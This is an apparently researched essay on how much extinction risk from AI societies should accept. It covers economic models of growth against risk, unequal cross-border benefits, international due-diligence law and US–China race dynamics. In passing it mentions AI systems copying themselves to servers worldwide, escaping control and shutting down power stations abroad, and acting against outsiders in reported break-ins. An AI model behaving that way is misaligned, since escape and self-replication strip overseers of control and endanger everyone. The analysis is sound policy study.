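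A safer AI leads to a higher total risk because the decision-maker uses it for so much longer. This happens without any rival, whereas the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues modelled occurs in a race between states.

Jones describes the yearly risks as "completely made up", and some people who worry about AI have much larger numbers in mind. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the AI Futures Project has proposed capping each company's risk at, for example, 1 percent a month, or about 12 percent a year. With v at 6, growth would have to exceed 72 percent a year to justify that risk.

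### When extra wealth stops helping

Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so enough wealth can make up for almost any danger. Many economists assume that the value of extra consumption falls faster than this. They measure how fast it falls with a number called risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If risk aversion is 2, Jones's inputs give a year of life a utility of 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. A year of life today has a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth could raise that above 7.

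With so little to gain, the decision-maker becomes far more careful. If AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, it uses AI for 4.5 years, which raises consumption by 57 percent and brings a total extinction risk of 4 percent. If risk aversion is 3, it stops after 2.4 years, when the total risk is 2 percent.

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which all of the risk comes at the moment the world adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live to 100 on average. His acceptable-risk limits are:

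| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption would raise the value of life from 6 to 7. If people would otherwise stay at 6 forever, that gain would justify an extinction risk of up to one in seven, or 14 percent. But ordinary growth would bring them closer to 7 anyway, which halves the limit to 7.1 percent.

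Longer lives would justify much more risk than greater wealth because additional years don't lose their value the way additional wealth does. Someone who could live to 200 instead of 100 might accept a 50 percent chance of immediate death, since the average would still be 100 years. Jones's limits are lower than 50 percent because he gives later years less weight.

The case for taking a large risk therefore depends mostly on medical benefits, and it holds only if the dangerous AI is what extends people's lives. If hospitals and drug companies could get most of the benefit from safer, more specialised AI, longer lives would be a reason to adopt that AI quickly and delay the more dangerous kind.

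Jones also points out that his method treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same danger in both cases. Many people would consider extinction much worse, so they would accept less risk.

### A limit of 0.28 percent

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a much stricter limit with a similar method. They imagine an AI that takes over the most important decisions and raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, but may kill everyone at once. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent (so that each year counts 3 percent less than the one before), the highest extinction risk worth accepting is 0.28 percent. With logarithmic utility, it is 45 percent.

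The 0.28 percent limit depends heavily on how good life already is. Growiec and Prettner give life a value of zero at a minimum level of consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum, as though someone could survive on roughly a dollar a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, life today would then be 99.5 percent as good as it could ever be, and a year of it would be worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones values a year of life at 6 years of consumption. Using 6 in Growiec and Prettner's formula, with everything else unchanged, raises the limit from 0.28 to about 16 percent.

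Another of their findings depends less on this assumption. Even with logarithmic utility, the decision-maker would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, it would give up about 80 percent. These sacrifices are less extreme than they sound, because an economy growing by 30 percent a year would make up for the larger one in about seven years. By comparison, Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020.

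Jones accepts much larger gambles but agrees on this point, calling any investment in reducing the risk "really valuable" in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* A limit on acceptable risk shows only whether using AI is better than never using it. If a few years of research could halve the danger, waiting might be better even if the danger is already below that limit.

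### Counting only people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient (Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will follow unless medicine improves enormously. The average person has about 40 years left. If AI could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching the AI with a chance x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

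(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom also lets the decision-maker wait while safety research lowers the danger. Waiting has a cost, since about 2.5 percent of people die each year before they can benefit. His formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

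(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate without the AI (2.5 percent), m₁ is the rate with it (0.07 percent), and r is the rate at which the danger shrinks. The table combines the risk at launch from this formula with the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly reduction in the danger | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
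|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting achieves little when safety research is very slow. When research is faster, each month of waiting reduces the risk more, so the decision-maker accepts much less risk before launching. Giving less weight to later years usually lengthens the wait, since most of the promised 1,400 years are far away. If the starting risk is 50 percent and safety progress is 1 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If life with the AI would also be twice as good, launching immediately is best again.

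Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore suggests developing the system quickly but slowing its adoption, with a pause of months or a few years before full deployment. This could work for a single decision-maker, but when a rival is close behind, a late pause can raise the total danger, as it does in Gan's model of two countries.

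In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he calls abhorrent under present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In a discussion of the paper, he adds that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach, though it may be part of a more plausible one.

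### Counting future generations

A decision-maker who cares about humanity's survival has less reason to hurry. People who die during the wait lose their chance of a longer life, but others are born and humanity goes on. Waiting endangers humanity only by leaving it exposed to other threats, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. Suppose the combined risk from these threats is 0.1 percent a year (m₀), a successful AI would reduce it to 0 (m₁), and safety research cuts the danger from AI by 10 percent a year. The formula then gives a launch risk of 0.9 percent instead of 19 percent. If the risk from AI starts at 20 percent, the wait is 29 years instead of 8 months.

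Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also compares the danger of AI with the danger of waiting. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and warns that selfish people who value their own survival would have reason to accept even more risk.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the limit. He lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points and assumes that AI brings infinite consumption. At a risk aversion of 2, the limit falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lives stay the same length, because there is more future to lose. If AI also doubles lifespans, the limit rises from 30 to 91 percent.

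The 91 percent figure depends heavily on population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate permanently raises annual population growth by half a percentage point. After a thousand years, there are about 150 times as many people as there would otherwise be, and he counts all of their lives as a benefit. In another example, the number of births each year is fixed, and doubling lifespans justifies a risk of at most 50 percent. Someone who doesn't think a larger population is better in itself has little reason to accept the 91 percent figure.

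Growiec and Prettner count future generations too, but at a discount rate of 3 percent, everything that happens more than 196 years from now makes up only about 0.28 percent of the total value. Their decision-maker would therefore accept certain extinction in 196 years in return for rapid growth until then. Without discounting, the decision-maker would not accept certain extinction at any date, because that would mean giving up an infinite future for a finite one.

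### Could growth make humanity safer?

Stopping technological progress might also be dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give two reasons why faster progress could make an eventual catastrophe less likely.

Faster progress means less time at each dangerous stage. For example, at a stage where engineered viruses are easy to make and vaccines are slow to arrive, the risk of extinction might be 0.2 percent a year. Over 100 years, the total risk would be 18 percent. Doubling the speed of progress would shorten the stage to 50 years and reduce the total to under 10 percent. A society that stopped at this stage permanently would almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

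Richer societies are also willing to give up more for safety, for the same reason that v rises in Jones's model. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and then fall as people spend more on preventing disasters, and growth brings the safer period sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the trade-off as accepting higher yearly risk in exchange for fewer years at risk. A later version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

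This argument is about speeding up technology in general and fits AI less well. Some danger comes from developing a new technology rather than from the time spent living with it. Running the same dangerous experiments sooner doesn't change their total risk, and running them too quickly to learn from each one can increase it. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) acknowledges that acceleration can do more harm than good if it adds enough danger directly or if policy fails badly enough. Both seem possible with AI, particularly when countries compete.

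The case for delaying AI also depends on the size of the other risks. Growiec and Prettner believe that AI whose safety nobody can guarantee is several orders of magnitude more dangerous than all other risks combined. Even if those other risks were as high as 0.1 percent a year, a five-year delay would add only about 0.5 percentage points of risk. The delay would make humanity safer if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that.

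### How much safety does a delay buy?

Nobody knows how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both a low monthly risk and a short delay without knowing this. Development would take 18 months at full speed. The regulator limits the risk to about 1 percent a month and the delay to 12 months.

Without safety research, the last model in this scenario would be 57 times too dangerous, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. At the speed Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all compute goes to safety, so the work would take 17.2 of the 30 months available. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

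In one plan that comes close to this minimum, the developer spends the delay entirely on safety research, then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken. Because its compute quadruples every year, a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute for research that would have taken half, and can use the rest to keep improving safety. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have got from AI over five years.

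If the catastrophe means extinction, an 8 percent risk is still above Jones's limit for 10 percent growth at a risk aversion of 2, but far below his limit if AI also doubles people's lifespans. People might therefore still disagree about whether to go ahead, even after a successful year of delay.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

A decision-maker may not know whether AI is dangerous at all. Suppose that widespread use is worth 1 point a year for ten years if the AI is safe. There is a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case widespread use costs 100 points and nobody can undo the damage. The decision-maker can adopt it everywhere now, wait a year, or try it for a year in 5 percent of the economy. In this invented example, the expected results are:

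| | Waiting reveals the danger | Only use reveals the danger | Only use reveals it, and a small trial can cause the full disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere now | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| Wait a year, then decide | +7.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Try it in 5 percent of the economy, then decide | +6.2 | +6.2 | −12.8 |

Waiting is best if the danger becomes clear with time, for example because researchers can study the AI in a laboratory. If only use reveals the danger, we learn nothing by waiting, and a small trial is much better. But a trial is worthless if it can cause the full disaster, since nobody would survive to use the results.

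In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that a society that learns about a technology's dangers over time should adopt it gradually, usually starting slowly and speeding up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a more powerful technology would also do more harm if it went wrong. That makes it more important to learn about the dangers first.

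Gans (2024) (a different economist from Gan) reaches a different conclusion for cases where people learn about AI's harms by using it. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, and the case for it is stronger if people can reverse it. For example, a hospital can go back to human radiologists if its software misses tumours. Anthropic could learn in this way from the false tip to the Philadelphia police because the tip did little harm. People would not get a second chance if an AI had copied itself to servers around the world.

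The two results are compatible, and they suggest different speeds for different uses. Fast adoption makes most sense where mistakes are visible, limited and easy to correct, as in much office work. Waiting makes most sense for AI that controls weapons or does AI research, where a single mistake might be irreversible.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back. The company may know more about the danger than the regulator, but it cares less about harm to others or gains more from success. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the company may scale up in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in.

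A company can still go slower than the cap. Because it is less cautious than society, it will do so only when it has learned something that should worry society even more. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know everything the company knows, though it still has to judge the danger from its own evidence when it sets the cap.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model covers both development and deployment, so a government could apply such a limit to the training of stronger models and to the number of ministries that let AI make decisions. With more time, people may also be able to prepare vaccines, laws or better safeguards. If harms are harder to fix once a technology is widely used, as Koh and Sanguanmoo assume, that is another reason to scale up slowly.

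## What changes when the people at risk are not the people who benefit?

A decision-maker for the whole world would weigh everyone's benefits against everyone's risk. But a country that adopts AI may keep much of the growth for its own people, while a catastrophe would kill people everywhere. People who share the risk but get less of the growth have reason to want less AI, and sometimes none.

Jones doesn't consider such a split, but his formula extends to it easily. The figures below are an illustration built on his assumptions and are not his own results. Suppose country A's consumption grows by 10 percent for every year that it uses AI, at a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent for everyone. With logarithmic utility, A wants to use AI for 40 years. Country B faces the same risk but receives only a share s of the growth. B would like A to use AI for this many years:

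T = 1/δ − v / (s × g)

Here δ is the yearly risk, g is A's growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life in B, measured in years of B's consumption. If B is as rich as the United States, v is 6. If B gets 80 percent of A's growth, its preferred time is 100 − 6/0.08, or 25 years. If the result is negative, B wants no AI.

| B's share of the growth | B is as rich as A | B has a tenth of A's consumption |
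|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 years | 63 years |
| 80% | 25 years | 54 years |
| 60% | none | 38 years |
| 50% | none | 26 years |
| 37% or less | none | none |

Unequal benefits create a conflict even if both countries agree about every fact. If B is as rich as A but gets 80 percent as much growth from AI, it would like A to stop using AI after 25 years, though it would still prefer 40 years of use to none. Below about 74 percent, B would prefer none. At 50 percent, A's 40 years of use raise A's expected utility from 6 to 6.7 and lower B's from 6 to 5.4.

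Poorer societies may accept more risk because extra money benefits them more. Cutting consumption to a tenth lowers v from 6 to 3.7. Jones makes the same point about people in the poorest countries and low-income people in the United States. The formula measures the value of life in money, which is worth more to someone who has little of it, so a lower v doesn't mean that their lives matter less.

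The second lesson is less certain than the first. If risk aversion is 2 instead of 1, Jones's inputs imply that life on less than a seventh of average American consumption is worse than death. That is absurd, so we can't use this version to judge what poor countries would accept. For an equally rich outsider, the cut-off stays at 60 percent of the growth, but a yearly risk of 0.5 percent would lower it to 30 percent.

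*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, comes closest to this calculation. It combines Jones's model with the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. The loser faces the same risk as the winner but gets only a fraction of the winner's consumption. In one example, the loser gets 70 percent, and the leader has half the head start it would need to choose freely. To keep the follower from overtaking, the leader uses AI for the equivalent of 139 years instead of 40. The chance of survival falls from 67 to 25 percent, and both sides end up worse off than without AI.

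Currie doubts that losing would be much worse than this, because defeated Japan had about 77 percent of America's GDP per person by 1980. A fixed gap of that kind also wouldn't make the loser want a shorter period of AI use, since the disagreement about when to stop comes from slower growth. If B's consumption were always 70 percent of A's, and so grew just as fast, B would choose about 44 years.

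### What reaches other countries?

Nobody has measured the share s, and it probably varies a lot between benefits. Sending a finished weather forecast to another country costs almost nothing, and the same is true of the security proofs that Claude wrote for open-source software. Medicines spread more slowly. Combinations of HIV drugs transformed treatment in rich countries from 1996, but they cost more than $10,000 per patient a year. In 2001 an Indian manufacturer offered a generic version for about $350, but many African patients still waited years for treatment.

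Such delays matter because, in Jones's model, longer lives justify far more risk than greater wealth does. If a cure reaches a country ten years late, the country loses part of the benefit that counts most, and patients who die in the meantime get none of it.

AI itself can also cross borders, as its heavy use in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore shows. But to use it, people need electricity, a good internet connection and a model that works in their language, and people in the Global South still use generative AI much less than people in the Global North.

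Sharing AI can also spread its dangers. Suppose that publishing a model's weights raises B's share of the growth from 60 to 80 percent, but also gives criminals access to the model, which raises the yearly risk from 1 to 1.4 percent. An equally rich B would still want no AI. Sharing medicines or forecasts avoids this problem because B benefits without A giving everyone a dangerous capability.

B's share could be negative. If companies in A replace call centres in B with software, B loses income while A's companies and their customers keep the savings. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, could come to control much of the world's mental work and then pressure a whole country by denying it critical applications. Workers would lose bargaining power too, much as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

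None of this requires an accident or a disobedient AI. Carvalho presents it as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome in which most people become destitute and elites may see no reason to keep them alive. Most losses of income would be far less severe. Carvalho also notes that the companies' power over other countries depends on how hard it is to catch up with them. Open-weight models trail the leading models by only a short time, which offers some protection, but America's much larger lead in compute is harder to close.

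### May a country impose the risk without consent?

One answer is to add up everyone's welfare. In the example where B is as rich as A and gets half of the growth, 40 years of AI use raise each person's welfare by 0.70 in A and lower it by 0.64 in B. Total welfare rises slightly if the two populations are equal, but falls if B has more than about 1.1 times as many people as A. The United States has only about 4 percent of the world's population, so if it is A, this could be a strong argument against going ahead. But if people in B consume only a tenth as much as people in A, they also gain slightly, and total welfare rises whatever the size of B's population.

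Many philosophers think this sum leaves out something important, because it would let A gamble with B's lives whenever A gained enough. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asks how small a chance of harm has to be before imposing it stops violating a person's rights. It's hard to give a principled number. If imposing any risk at all violated rights, nobody would be allowed to drive, since every driver slightly endangers strangers.

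Sven Ove Hansson suggests a way around this in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He argues that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, except where the risk is part of a fair system that works to their advantage. Pedestrians accept some danger from ambulances and delivery vans partly because they also benefit from these vehicles. By this standard, A may have a case if B gets 80 percent of the growth, which leaves B better off than without AI, but it has none if an equally rich B gets 50 percent. Even at 80 percent, the system may not be fair if A alone decides when to stop.

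Asking everyone for consent seems fairer, but requiring unanimous consent would be unworkable because any one of nearly 200 governments could block a technology that all the others wanted. A government's consent may also mean little to citizens who never chose that government.

A could instead pay B for having borne the risk, but only if humanity survives. In the example with equal populations, equal starting wealth and a 50 percent share, A consumes 55 times as much after 40 years as it does today, and B consumes 7.4 times as much. B would need about 19 times its current consumption to make the gamble worthwhile. If A made up the difference, it would still have 43 times its current consumption, and both countries would be better off than without AI.

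This is more hopeful than the earlier two-country example, in which A's gain was too small to compensate B. But it assumes logarithmic utility and enormous growth, and it depends on A keeping its promise decades later, when B might be too weak to enforce it. Even generous compensation for a risk also doesn't mean that the people exposed to it agreed to it.

People who want to go faster reply that slowing down also causes deaths. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called such preventable deaths a form of murder. The paper treats his argument as an example of using an uncertain future to create an obligation in the present.

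Deaths from delaying AI should be counted, and Jones's model measures them in the same units as extinction. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths from the day it was adopted, a one-year delay would lead to about as many deaths, on average, as an extra extinction risk of 0.75 percentage points. The delay would save lives on average if it reduced the risk by more than that. Real medicines will take longer and save fewer people at first, so a smaller reduction would be enough.

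The comparison with murder is weaker. Most people think endangering a stranger is worse than failing to invent a cure that would save one. A government that forbids patients to use an existing cure is harder to defend, and Nozick offers a principle for such cases. If people stop someone from doing something ordinary and important because it might harm them, they should compensate that person for the disadvantage. His example is a person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive. In his view, people owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on others. If the danger is as large as in Jones's examples, outsiders who want A to delay AI might owe something to A's patients, but hardly anything to A's investors.

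Nobody knows whether it is that large, so much depends on who has the burden of proof. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) argues that supporters of artificial general intelligence should have to show that its risks are manageable, rather than opponents having to show that they aren't. This seems fair when people impose the risk on others. But it doesn't settle whose idea of "manageable" counts. In the table above, A and an equally rich outsider can disagree about what is manageable even with the same evidence.

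### What does international law require?

International law has long limited the harm a country may cause its neighbours from its own territory. After fumes from a smelter in Trail, Canada, damaged farmland in the United States, arbitrators held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in ways that cause significant injury in another. The International Court of Justice added in its Corfu Channel judgment that states must not knowingly allow others to use their territory against the rights of other states. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) explains that the duty depends on the state having power over the source of the risk and knowing of the risk or anticipating it. The United States has such power over AI laboratories on its soil. After the break-ins that Anthropic reported, it would struggle to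 claim that it had no warning of AI systems acting against outsiders.

The fullest statement of the duty is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). They cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of lesser harm. A state must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or at least minimise the risk. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state that did everything it reasonably could has not broken it, even if disaster follows. The duty continues over time, because an earthquake may make a safe reservoir dangerous, or scientists may discover a weakness that was there all along, as they might in an AI system already in wide use.

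The law gives other states, including B, a right to take part in planning how to manage the risk, but they can't veto the activity.

The draft articles apply only to harm with physical consequences. The International Law Commission deliberately excluded damage from economic and social policies, which leaves out B's lost jobs and bargaining power. The rules cover an accidental explosion of stockpiled weapons, but not the chance that someone will use them in a war. By analogy, they would cover an engineered virus that leaked from a laboratory, and perhaps an AI system that escaped and shut down power stations abroad. They would not cover the danger that A's progress frightens B into dropping its own safety tests.

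In July 2025, the International Court of Justice strengthened the duty in an advisory opinion on climate change. *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Foster, 2025) explains that states must do more as the possible harm becomes more likely or more serious. They must also regulate private companies, and any state may complain if another fails to do so. An article on the law blog Völkerrechtsblog adds that a state breaks the duty if it ignores plausible signs of a risk, even before the science is certain. A state can also break the duty before any harm has occurred, and only a claim for compensation requires proof of what caused the harm. Both points would matter for extinction, since nobody could bring a case afterwards.

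However, the opinion is not binding, and it concerns the environment. A summary of a lecture on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast says the Court left open whether a similar duty covers other kinds of harm. Verfassungsblog points out that the Court treated due diligence as a standard for carrying out some other obligation. A lawyer must first find such an obligation to apply the standard to AI.

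*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) bases states' duty to protect people from AI on the right to life. It combines this right with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify ignoring a serious or irreversible threat. Human rights law doesn't bind AI companies directly, but it requires states to protect people from them. It also has a practical advantage, because courts and committees that can hear complaints already exist.

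Druzin and colleagues argue, in part, that no aim, however legitimate, could be proportionate to human extinction. That is convincing if extinction is certain, but states have to decide how to act when it is only possible, and they allow many useful activities that carry a small chance of killing people. The right to life can also support adopting AI. Druzin and colleagues note that UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI to protect that right, for example against disease outbreaks. So the duty to protect life probably requires governments to take the risk of extinction seriously, but it doesn't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

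These arguments also apply to adoption. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* describes a UN human rights office report that covers states' duties when they buy or deploy AI as well as when they develop it. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* is more cautious, saying that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents on their territory. An AI agent's actions don't automatically count as a state's, and a state may not be responsible for harm that nobody could foresee. No central authority enforces the rules, and geopolitical divisions often stop the Security Council from acting. Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds that the rules on liability and compensation for cross-border AI harm are also underdeveloped.

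Some of the law on due diligence may become clearer, because the International Law Commission took it up as a general topic in 2025. The first report on the topic, in April 2026, acknowledged that the duty's legal character is uncertain. Governments have disagreed for years about how it applies even to ordinary cyberattacks.

### What have other countries asked for?

Many governments outside the United States and China seem more concerned with getting a fair share of AI's benefits than with its worst risks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer. Much of their AI policy aims at access to computing power, worker training, AI that works in local languages, and industries of their own.

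Governments have also written rules about risk, but only 22 percent of the provisions in the study are legally binding. No jurisdiction in the study outside the European Union legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions address how people use an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Governments can therefore enforce most of them only after someone misuses a system, which is too late to prevent an existential catastrophe.

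These priorities fit the calculation above, in which poorer countries accept more risk and every country accepts more as its share grows. But they don't show that governments have weighed the danger and accepted it. Some may think extinction is far-fetched, and others may see no way to influence companies they can neither license nor tax. Schwab and colleagues discuss the policy researcher Anton Leicht's view that these countries bear AI's disruption while capturing few of its gains. He advises them to focus on how people use AI within their borders, because their laws have little effect on American developers. That could protect them from some harms of their own adoption, but not from an AI that escapes in California.

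Some countries have gone further than Leicht recommends. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the study, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several members of the G7. Poorer countries have had less influence internationally. Eleven countries outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI. Five were Latin American and the others were rich, and none came from Africa or South or Southeast Asia.

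The strongest public demand for limits has come from Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. On 7 September 2026, he warned that advanced AI could pose an existential risk and asked the countries that develop AI or supply its components to agree on things it must never be allowed to do (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). More than 300 experts and 90 organisations had already asked governments to reach such an agreement by the end of 2026. The UN has also set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue on AI governance, where other countries can raise the matter.

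Small states have sometimes achieved more than their size suggests. The climate opinion began as a campaign by law students, which Vanuatu's government took to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly could put a similar question about AI to the Court, and neither the United States nor China could veto it. The answer would not bind either country, but it could settle whether the duty to protect other countries from smoke and carbon dioxide also applies to AI.

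## Is racing in a country's own interest, and what would stop it?

Other countries can ask the United States and China to slow down, but those two governments will probably agree only if they think slowing down serves them. Whether it does depends partly on what each expects the other to do. If racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to stop is worth little because each would gain by breaking it. If each would rather stop if the other does too, they are in a trust dilemma. Each is still better off racing if its rival races, but neither has a reason to cheat if it trusts the other to stop.

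### What separates the two dilemmas

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from RAND, produce both situations from one small model. Two countries each develop powerful AI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the added danger. Accelerating against a rival that doesn't is worthwhile if

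(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 percent (invented numbers). Accelerating alone then adds 20 points before the cost of the danger. One country's expected results are:

| | Danger costs 10 | Danger costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| It alone accelerates | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |

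When the danger subtracts 10 points, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When it subtracts 30, a country that accelerates alone ends up with 50 points instead of 60, so it would rather keep to the normal pace if its rival does. But if its rival accelerates, accelerating too adds 20 points in both columns.

The model represents adoption with B, a country's gain from using AI its rival developed. If B were 70 instead of 20, accelerating alone would add only 7.5 points, and a danger that subtracts 10 points would be enough to make restraint worthwhile. A country therefore has less reason to try to win the race if it can quickly adopt its rival's AI and the rival allows this. Abraham and colleagues don't study development and adoption as separate strategies, though they note that China may care more about spreading AI and the United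 States more about building it.

Governments can also revise their choices, so the threat of retaliation can sustain an agreement even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the case where the danger counts as a loss of 10, suppose that in each round before powerful AI arrives, a country gets 2 points if both go slowly, 1 if both accelerate, 3 if it accelerates alone and 0 if only its rival does. If cheating by one country makes both accelerate from then on, RAND's formula implies that neither gains by cheating as long as AI is less than 50 percent likely to arrive in any one round. When powerful AI is close, too few rounds are likely to remain for retaliation to deter cheating, which is a reason to make an agreement early.

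### Does racing serve the country that races?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should want to avoid a race. Those reasons are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that rivals know this and care most about survival. If those claims are true, a race would raise the risk of war and of losing control of the AI. Even if the United States won, its democracy might end, because the few people in command of the AI could overpower their own country too.

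In Katzke and Futerman's numerical example, a state gets 10 points if it and its rival both refrain from racing, 2 if only it races, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. It should therefore refrain if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. If mutual restraint were worth 3 points instead of 10, the threshold would be 50 percent. The more two states have to lose from a race, the less they need to trust each other, which is why Katzke and Futerman think even quite imperfect inspections could sustain an agreement.

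They also describe a case in which a government would still race. The government thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China builds one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so racing looks less risky. This conclusion depends on treating Chinese dominance and extinction as equally bad, and on the 20 percent staying the same whatever the government does.

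In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think that whether a country races affects whether its rival does. They start from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind, in which each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0.

They then lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because it would raise several risks at once, including nuclear war. Technical work on making AI follow its developers' intentions would address only one of the five kinds of catastrophe they list. Much safety research also assumes that developers can stop. Finding that a model is dangerous does little good if its owner can't risk holding it back. Finally, they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring dominance. Rivals could steal the model, sabotage data centres, or stay close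 enough behind to defend themselves.

Racing then scores the same as restraint if the rival holds back and 1 point higher if the rival races, so it is never the worse choice. The case against racing therefore also depends on restraint making the rival less likely to race. If a rival is 90 percent likely to race against a country that races, restraint is the better choice under these payoffs only if it lowers that probability below 60 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely on the order of the payoffs more than on their size. They expect restraint to make the rival substantially less likely to race, partly because they saw little sign in 2025 that China was racing to build such AI. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

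People who think falling behind is worse than racing doubt that rivals would hold back if their own country did. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Supporters of racing also argue that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that self-improving AI could turn a small lead into dominance before anyone else could respond. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a more practical argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The institute argues that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion on its way to superintelligence, so the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone.

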